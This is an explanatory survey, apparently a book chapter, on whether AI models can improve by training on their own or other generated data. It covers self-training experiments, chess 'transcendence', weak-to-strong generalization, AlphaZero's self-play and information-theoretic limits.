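Most collapse experiments used very small models, and stronger models might behave differently. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens, and the researchers trained it further on them. It began each text either with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

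The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

| Model | Real tokens at the start of each text | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
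| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

No average rose above its starting point. Perplexity on the original training text also got worse over the three rounds in every setting. Without a prompt, the larger model improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round, then worsened to 10.24 by the third.

These declines of one or two points are much milder than the degradation that produced lists of jackrabbits. To check whether the extra training itself was to blame, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of real text instead. The 7B model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6 with one collection of text and to 66.3 with another. The 13B model's score hardly moved, at 65.3 and 65.1, compared with 64.5 after a round of training on its own text. The evidence is therefore stronger for the smaller model, because the larger one did not gain from real text either.

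The decline is more likely due to the quality of the generated text than to a loss of variety. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare generated passages with passages from the original training text. When the 7B model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred the generated passage in 11% of comparisons after the first round and 1.4% after the third. The researchers also measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent link with the scores.

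*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code after 40 passes of training on text it had written without any prompt. Training on a matched amount of ordinary text brought no such gains. Some of the improvements were temporary, and other models did not respond in the same way.

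This does not contradict the proof, which concerns a successor that matches the old model's probabilities exactly. Real training does not produce an exact match, and a test usually scores only the model's most probable answer. A slight shift towards answers that were already probable could raise the model's score without teaching it anything new. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* attributes the effect to text concentrated on the outputs to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

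Another experiment suggests that such gains may be limited. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Training a new model partly on text from an earlier one with the same design and data lowered the loss. Averaging the predictions of many ordinary models also lowered it, and with enough models in the average, self-trained models did no better than ordinary ones. The estimated limits of the loss were 3.32 for self-trained models and 3.31 for ordinary ones. In this case, training on a model's own text seems to have given a single network some of the benefit of averaging.

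### Rewriting a scarce source

Self-generated text is more useful when the model bases it on documents it has not fully learned. In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite a small collection of documents many times in different styles. They then trained the same model on the rewrites, so any gain could not have come from a stronger model.

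On QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, training on the original documents raised the score by at most 3.5%, while training on the same number of tokens of rewritten versions raised it by 16.6%. Each doubling of the number of rewrites added roughly the same amount, even after hundreds of versions of each document. A system that looks up the relevant passages and shows them to the model while it answers gained about 22%, so training on rewrites gave the model most of the benefit of having the text in front of it.

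The original documents already contained the facts. A network trained on one sentence many times may learn only to reproduce that sentence, whereas training on several versions of it makes the fact easier to use in answering a new question. This improves sample efficiency beyond what repetition alone can achieve.

The method worked much less well in anatomy. Training on the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* added at most 1.5% on a standard anatomy test, and training on rewrites of it added at most 3.0%. Letting the model look up passages added 12.6%. The researchers suspect that the QuALITY questions fit their documents closely because people wrote them about those texts, while the anatomy questions probably came from other sources.

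For self-improvement to be recursive, each improved model would have to write better training data than its predecessor. Kotha and colleagues tested whether this happens. For a student with 8 billion parameters, replacing a 3-billion-parameter writer with one of 8 billion raised the gain by 3.8%. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion added only another 1.2%. Writers already trained on the documents produced rewrites no more useful than those of writers that had not been. Rewriting is an easy task, so beyond a fairly low level, a more capable writer helps little, and the gains from repeating the loop level off.

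### Generated text in the first stage of training

Developers also use rewrites when they train a model from scratch. Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 32 encyclopedia-style versions of each of their 164,000 web documents. Mixing these with the real text lowered the loss on unseen web pages from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that training without the rewrites would need 1.48 times as much real text to reach the same loss.

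The rewrites were far less effective per token than real text. At an average of 708 tokens each, they total about 3.7 billion tokens, but they had the same effect as roughly 96 million additional tokens of real text. They may still be worthwhile for a developer who has run out of text but not computing power.

Joining all the versions of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64, slightly better than putting the original first. The researchers suggest that predicting a detailed document from a vaguer summary is harder, and so more instructive, than the reverse. This resembles Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated reasoning that leads from one piece to the next raised the figure further, to 1.80.

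Part of these gains might come from distillation, because Llama is larger than the student and was trained on far more text. However, Kim and colleagues found that a student five times as large gained more from the same generated data. If a student were only learning what its teacher already knew, one would expect a stronger student to gain less.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) uses no outside teacher. The method finds pairs of related documents in a training collection and trains a model to write one document in each pair from the other. That model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and the developers train on the old and new documents together. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion tokens, the method improved on a baseline with the same computing budget. The improvement came from relationships between documents, which ordinary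 training largely misses because it treats each document separately.

### What the successful methods add

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement succeed because people "inject external intelligence" into the pipelines. This outside contribution can take several forms, some harder to replace than others.

Source documents contribute the most in the rewriting experiments because they hold facts and connections that the model has not yet absorbed and could not have supplied alone. They also limit what the model can learn, as they do when it trains on the same text repeatedly. A thousand versions of an anatomy textbook will not contain the results of an experiment that nobody has done.

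Filters can add information too, if they keep good text more often than bad. If the model that answers correctly 60% of the time generates the text, a filter that keeps 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones leaves a training set that is 82% correct. A successor that imitates this set perfectly will be right 82% of the time, and a second round with the same filter raises accuracy to 93%. A filter that keeps correct and wrong answers equally often leaves accuracy at 60%.

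Nakamura and colleagues tried a filter that relied only on the model's own probabilities. They had the 7B model write three billion tokens and kept either the most predictable third, the middle third or the least predictable third. The average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, so none beat the original 59.9. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that uses more information. Whenever the model stops improving on a reference set of text, the system retrains the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source document, and helping the model with what it has yet to learn. These rewards are therefore based partly on the source documents and the reference set, not only on the model's own preferences.

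People also choose the documents, write the prompts and decide how to mix generated text with real text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) tested a simple design in which a model continued 10 billion tokens of real text to produce another 10 billion. Training on the combined text worked as well as training on 20 billion tokens of real text, but doing better than real text required more deliberate rewriting. Developers still find the best design by trial and error. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the prompt, the generator and the source text separately, training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. Its team then settled on a recipe for a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

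These experiments do not show that the designer has to be human. A capable model could write the prompts, run the comparisons and choose the recipe itself, and it might find a much better recipe. That would be self-improvement through research, the second of the two routes, and the limits on unfiltered imitation do not apply to it.

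## A chess model that outplayed the players it learned from

A model that trains on its own text learns its own mistakes. Human writing comes from many people, who often make different mistakes, and a model that learns from all of them can sometimes do better than the best of them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three small models on games between weak chess players, and two of the models then played better than any player in their training data.

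### Learning chess from weak players

The games came from Lichess, a free chess website that rates its players. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from 2023 and made three training sets, with maximum player ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on each set and named the three models ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500.

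Each ChessFormer learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". The models never saw a board, a list of rules or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, at three difficulty levels that they had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

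ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when almost all the randomness was removed from their choice of moves. For ChessFormer 1000, this was 450 to 500 points above the strongest players in its data, enough that it should score more than nine points out of ten against them. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

### What temperature does

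Temperature, written τ, controls how randomly a program chooses the next token from a language model's probabilities. The usual method raises each probability p(y) to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour more likely tokens, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely one.

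Suppose a chess position offers five plausible moves. Every player chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. A model that perfectly imitates these players learns the same percentages, but how often it plays each move depends on the sampling temperature.

| Temperature | Best move | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45% | 14% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
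| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model is exactly as good as the players. At a temperature near zero, it chooses the most likely move, which works like a vote among the players. This move is always right because the players' mistakes are spread over four moves, each less popular than the best one.

The advantage grows over a series of moves. In ten such positions in a row, a player has a 0.6% chance of finding the best move every time, while the model always finds it. The model can therefore play a game that none of the players it learned from was likely to play, even though they often chose each of its moves.

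In real games the effect was smaller. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by ChessFormer 1000 and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of that gain came from a few positions, in some of which the chance rose by more than five percentage points. Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so a model can gain a lot by avoiding a few serious mistakes.

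### When a vote beats the best player

Zhang and colleagues prove when this can happen under simplified conditions. Let f₁ to f_k be the players, or "experts", with f_i(y|x) the probability that player i makes move y in position x. A reward measures how good each move is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test positions. A model achieves transcendence if it earns more than the best expert:

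R(model) > max R(f_i)

They assume that all the experts face the same positions and contribute equally to the data, and that the model has unlimited data and learns it perfectly. It then learns the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Their first proposition is that a model sampling from this average at its own probabilities never achieves transcendence. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

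R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

The second proposition concerns low temperatures. If always choosing the most likely move gets a higher reward than the best expert does, the model achieves transcendence at every temperature below some threshold. Otherwise, there is no such threshold.

Two further propositions describe cases in which f_max does win. One concerns a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random, which shows that the "vote" does not even require several voters. The other concerns specialists. Imagine ten players, each of whom plays perfectly in one of ten equally common kinds of position and chooses at random among five moves in all the others. In any position, one player contributes a certain best move and the other nine contribute a one-in-five chance of it, so its average probability is

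0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

Each of the other four moves has a probability of 18%. Each player finds the best move in 28% of positions, but a model that always chooses the most likely move finds it in every position.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

A vote only removes mistakes that the players don't share. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise one always makes a bad pawn move and the other a bad bishop move. A model that imitates both equally will choose the best move 40% of the time and each mistake 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature toward zero makes the model almost always choose its most likely move, so its success rate rises from 40% to nearly 100%. If both players make the same bad pawn move instead, the model will choose that move 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature will reduce its success rate from 40% to nearly zero.

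Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. They examined positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games from each training set and found that players' choices varied less in sets with higher maximum ratings. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because few middlegame positions occur often enough to be counted, and they did not train models on sets of games that differed only in diversity. They did vary diversity in a simpler simulation, in which five artificial experts sorted random data into ten classes. The model beat the best expert only when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

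Maia, an older chess program, learned to predict human moves, with nine versions for players rated from 1100 to 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every version plays above the level of its training games, and compare the weakest to "a committee of 1100-rated players". The weakest version's Lichess profile shows a rating of 1582. But Maia still blunders. When a human makes a terrible mistake, such as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, which suggests that many players would have made it.

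It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they compared each model only with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text. They also caution that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

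### Combining what different people know

People also know different things, and they tend to write about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes scattered errors, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, it learns each subject mainly from the people who understand it. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

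The researchers tested all three on an invented world, a network of facts about fictional people and places that no model could have seen. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about it, and the researchers trained language models on the paragraphs. In the denoising test, 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from their writing and answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

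Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each is right half the time overall. If the doctor writes 90% of the text about medicine and the lawyer 90% of the text about law, a model that imitates the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, without any change in temperature. This is consistent with the first proposition, which assumes that every expert contributes equally on every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

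E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question and g is the share of the text about it that the expert writes. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to write more about it. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

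Skill generalisation was much harder. For example, a question might ask for a person's country of birth when one expert knows the town where the person was born and another knows which country that town is in. A billion-parameter model that had learned almost all the separate facts answered only 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering.

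This ability matters most for superintelligence, because it can produce answers that are new to everyone who contributed to the data. A model trained on the whole scientific literature might connect findings from fields whose researchers never read one another's work. But the experiment tested only two-step combinations of recorded facts, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which means learning an ability that none of the sources has.

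### Why a second vote adds little

Recursive self-improvement would require this gain to repeat. Suppose a developer trains a successor to ChessFormer 1000 on games that the old model played at a temperature of 0.001. In the position with five plausible moves, the old model always plays the best one, so the successor learns to play it every time. The successor then plays as well at a temperature of 1 as the old model did near zero, but lowering its temperature doesn't improve its play any further. In a position where the players' most common move was a mistake, the successor's training games contain only that mistake.

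The first vote has therefore removed most of the disagreement that made voting useful. This is an inference from the propositions, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a second generation. A real successor would make some new random errors, but removing them with a second vote would mostly restore the level the first vote had reached. This loss of disagreement is an extreme case of the loss of variety that occurs when models train on their own text.

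In self-training experiments in other fields, most of the gain similarly came in the early rounds. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical scans and repeatedly relabels its own training images. The overlap between its labels and the correct outlines rose from 47.3% to 73.5% in the first round and to 76.7% in the second, then stopped improving because the remaining errors were systematic and carried over from each round to the next. In *DDSL* (2026), which applies self-training to financial markets, the first two of five rounds produced more than three quarters of the total gain. Neither system works by taking a vote among human experts, so this is only indirect evidence.

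The gains can shrink even with an outside check. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, repeatedly trained a 2-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only those with the correct final answer. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 41.9% to 52.5% in the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts stayed at about 83% after the first round, so the later rounds mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

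Developers could restore some disagreement by training several models separately and having them vote. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses this method for arithmetic, where networks trained on the same data differed widely in accuracy on harder problems. Large language models seem to differ less usefully in their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

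*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of equally capable models and found that the groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, partly because the diverse groups more often failed to agree on an answer. A developer who replaced human text with text from many models would probably get some of the benefit of learning from a crowd, but less than the number of models suggests.

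### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also outdo a single teacher if it already knows more than the teacher does. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, that of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They trained a small model on a task with correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger base model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

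PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy that learned from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a passage. Students recovered almost none of the gap on chess puzzles when the teacher was very weak, and usually about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues then changed the training on the language tasks to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's. This raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and strongest student.

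The teacher's labels show the student which task to perform, and the student draws on what it learned in its original training. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this can happen in a simplified network that starts with partial knowledge of the task. If the student had unlimited labels and fitted them perfectly, it would reproduce the teacher's mistakes and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as training continued.

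A chess model can have knowledge that it does not use. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a newer version of Maia that can imitate players of different ratings. They chose positions in which it blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. Its internal values represented threats and other chess concepts almost equally well in both cases. Retraining only the final layer raised its success rate in these positions from 14.4% to 82.8% when it imitated players rated below 1200. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players' games, so the experiment does not show that weak players' games contain all this knowledge.

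These results weaken Dearnaley's assumption that a smarter model needs a smarter writer for all its training data. A less capable model can label examples for a more capable successor, as long as the successor has already acquired the underlying ability elsewhere. But Burns and colleagues point out that their models' original training text included human-level work on similar tasks, and that superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. They also tried a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling data for the next. This helped on chess puzzles, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all with people's preferences.

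Later work has recovered much more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe training a 4-billion-parameter student to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using a teacher an eighth of its size. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels, so outside information guided their search. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, they found no significant improvement.

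## AlphaZero and where new knowledge comes from without new data

A vote among weak chess players can select a good move that many of them already play, but it can't find one that none of them has considered. In 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built game-playing programs that found such moves. The programs trained on no human games and generated all their training data by playing against themselves.

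### How AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random play.

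AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 and 1 that forecasts who will win. Before playing a move, the program uses both outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move on the way there. At each step, the simulation picks the move with the highest score:

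Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times. A move with P = 60% and N = 59 gets a bonus of 0.1c on top of its average value. An untried move with P = 10% gets a bonus of c, so the search is likely to try it soon. It will keep returning to that move only if the results are good.

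The search then gives each move a new probability, π, based on how often it tried the move. Suppose the network proposed three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search found that the first loses a large group of stones a few turns later. It might try the three moves 160, 1,360 and 80 times, which gives new probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5%. The program uses these probabilities to choose a move, then searches again for the other side. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

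Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term moves the value v towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's probabilities p towards those of the search. A network that learned to copy its own proposals would have no reason to change, like the self-imitating language models discussed earlier. AlphaGo Zero's network copies the search instead, and the search has looked ahead.

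The improved network guides the next round of searches. It gives the second move a high probability from the start, so the search can spend more of its simulations on what happens afterwards. DeepMind's system regularly tested the latest network in 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced the best one if the latest won more than 55% of them. The best network then played another 25,000 games against itself, and the cycle repeated.

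Initially, the network's outputs are meaningless, but even a game of random moves has a winner. Positions near the end are easiest to judge, so the network can learn about those first. The search can then use that knowledge to choose better moves slightly earlier in the game.

### Moves better than the network could propose

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

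Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of strong human players. This network improved faster at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. In this direct comparison, generated data produced a stronger player than human data did.

The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. The table gives the ratings from a tournament between several versions of AlphaGo, in which a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

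| Program | Human games in training | Looks ahead | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played the move it assigned the highest probability. Search added 2,130 rating points. If the usual rating formula holds for a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The moves in the training data were therefore far better than those the network could choose without search, even though none came from a stronger player.

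The table also shows how much the network learned from the search. Without looking ahead, it came within 89 points of AlphaGo Fan, which ran its own search on 176 graphics processors. The network could immediately choose moves that earlier networks had needed a long calculation to find.

Producing good data took a lot of computation. Each simulation normally runs the network once, so choosing a move takes about 1,600 runs, while training on a position takes about as much computation as three runs. If a game lasts around 200 moves, the first 4.9 million games contained about a billion positions, and the network trained on 1.4 billion, counting repeats. Self-play therefore took several hundred times as much computation as training. Dearnaley's calculation leaves out this kind of computation, but here it produced training data of a quality that the network could not otherwise reach.

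AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including standard sequences of moves in the corners, and came to prefer some variations that professionals had never played. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### One method for three games

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because the board is a uniform grid and a position means the same thing after a rotation or reflection. Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, have less regular rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that relied on Go's symmetries and called the more general program AlphaZero. They trained a separate copy for each game, with almost identical settings.

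AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches at a minute per move, the fully trained versions beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

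AlphaZero trained quickly largely because many chips worked in parallel. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and another 64 chips of a newer type to train the networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play within a day, with no human examples. This was not recursive self-improvement in I. J. Good's sense, because people designed the learning method and it stayed the same throughout. AlphaZero's progress makes a rapid rise in ability easier to imagine for a general AI, provided there is some substitute for the search and clear game results that AlphaZero learned from.

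### Thinking longer, then learning the answer

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, saw a general recipe in these results. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (October 2017), he describes a process that repeats two steps. In the first, amplification, a system uses a model many times to reach a better answer than the model could give in one attempt. In the second, now usually called distillation, the next model learns to give that better answer directly. If A_n is the model after n rounds, then

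A_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify(A_n))

In AlphaGo Zero, tree search is the amplification step. A model that answers questions could instead break a hard question into easier ones, answer each and combine the results, or think for longer. This process, known as iterated distillation and amplification, can continue as long as the amplified answers are better than the model's own. It stops when more thinking no longer changes the answer, even if that answer is wrong.

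Christiano's main interest was safety. He hoped that a model with good intentions would keep them as it thought longer and became more capable, whereas a search that pursued a simple goal in the real world might not preserve them. The recipe is also a specific version of the earlier reply to Dearnaley that a model can write better training data if it thinks first.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes an early test in which a language model solved addition problems step by step, and its next version learned to solve the same problems without writing out the steps. The new version could then reason step by step again. Addition is an easy place to start because each step is simple and the same few steps work for numbers of any length.

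*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes amplification for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly, so the method has no external reward. In OpenAI's description, people break each task into pieces that the existing model can already handle, and the combined solutions become training data for the next model. AlphaGo Zero also learns from its search, but it has an external reward because the rules of Go determine who wins each game.

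A commenter on Christiano's 2017 post pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both sides play badly. A model that thinks longer about an essay or a business plan gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable. If thinking longer leads a model to a convincing mistake, the next version will learn it.

### The data-processing inequality

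AlphaZero's success seems to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory. The theorem uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Suppose Y is computed from X, perhaps with random errors, and Z is computed from Y without any further access to X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, let X be the result of a fair coin toss, which carries one bit of information. A witness who reports it correctly 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If a second person relays that report correctly 90% of the time, the final account carries 0.32 bits. Retelling a story can lose information about what happened but cannot add any.

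Let X be the world, Y everything people have written about it, and Z the text written by a model that learned from Y. The inequality implies that the synthetic text cannot contain more information about the world than the human text does. Some people infer that training on synthetic text is pointless, which would make it impossible for models to improve themselves using text they generate.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. AlphaZero's trained network takes up megabytes, but a short program containing the rules of chess, the learning method and a random-number generator would produce it if run for long enough. By this measure, the network contains hardly more information than the short program, which suggests that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sign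 that the measure leaves out something important, since nobody can play superhuman chess just by reading the rules.

The theorem is correct, but it is a mistake to assume that a learner already has everything its data implies. Mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity set no limit on computing time, so a fact counts as available even if working it out would take a thousand years.

### Information that takes work to reach

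Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple example. This is a later version of the analysis of self-imitation discussed earlier, and its authors accept the data-processing inequality in full. They imagine a row of n positions that contains a single 1, with zeros everywhere else. The row determines exactly where the 1 is, but the learner has time to inspect only the first b positions. On average it then gains

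log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits of information about the location. With 1,024 positions, the full answer is worth 10 bits. A learner that inspects 512 positions has an even chance of finding the 1, which gives it all 10 bits. Otherwise it learns that the 1 is in the other half, which is worth one bit. The average is 5.5 bits. Inspecting 256 positions yields about 2.8 bits and inspecting 768 yields 8.

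The row is the same in every case, and the learner never gets more than the 10 bits it contains. Extra work only makes more of that information usable. Chess is similar, because the rules determine which moves win but a player has to examine many continuations to find them. A large number likewise determines its factors, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

This explains how a model can benefit from its own output. After a long search, it can add the answer to its successor's training data, and the successor can start from that answer. In the example of the row, the successor would already have the location of the 1 in memory.

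### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes limited computing power into account. They imagine compressing a dataset X into two parts, a program that predicts the data and a list of whatever the program failed to predict. Let P be a program that runs within a time limit T, and |P| its length in bits. The best program, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

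where the second term is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term at P* is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

A string of random digits has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than guessing. The repeating string 010101… has little of either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Ordinary text has a lot of both. The values depend on the learner's time limit, so a computation can increase epiplexity even though it cannot increase the information available to a learner with unlimited time.

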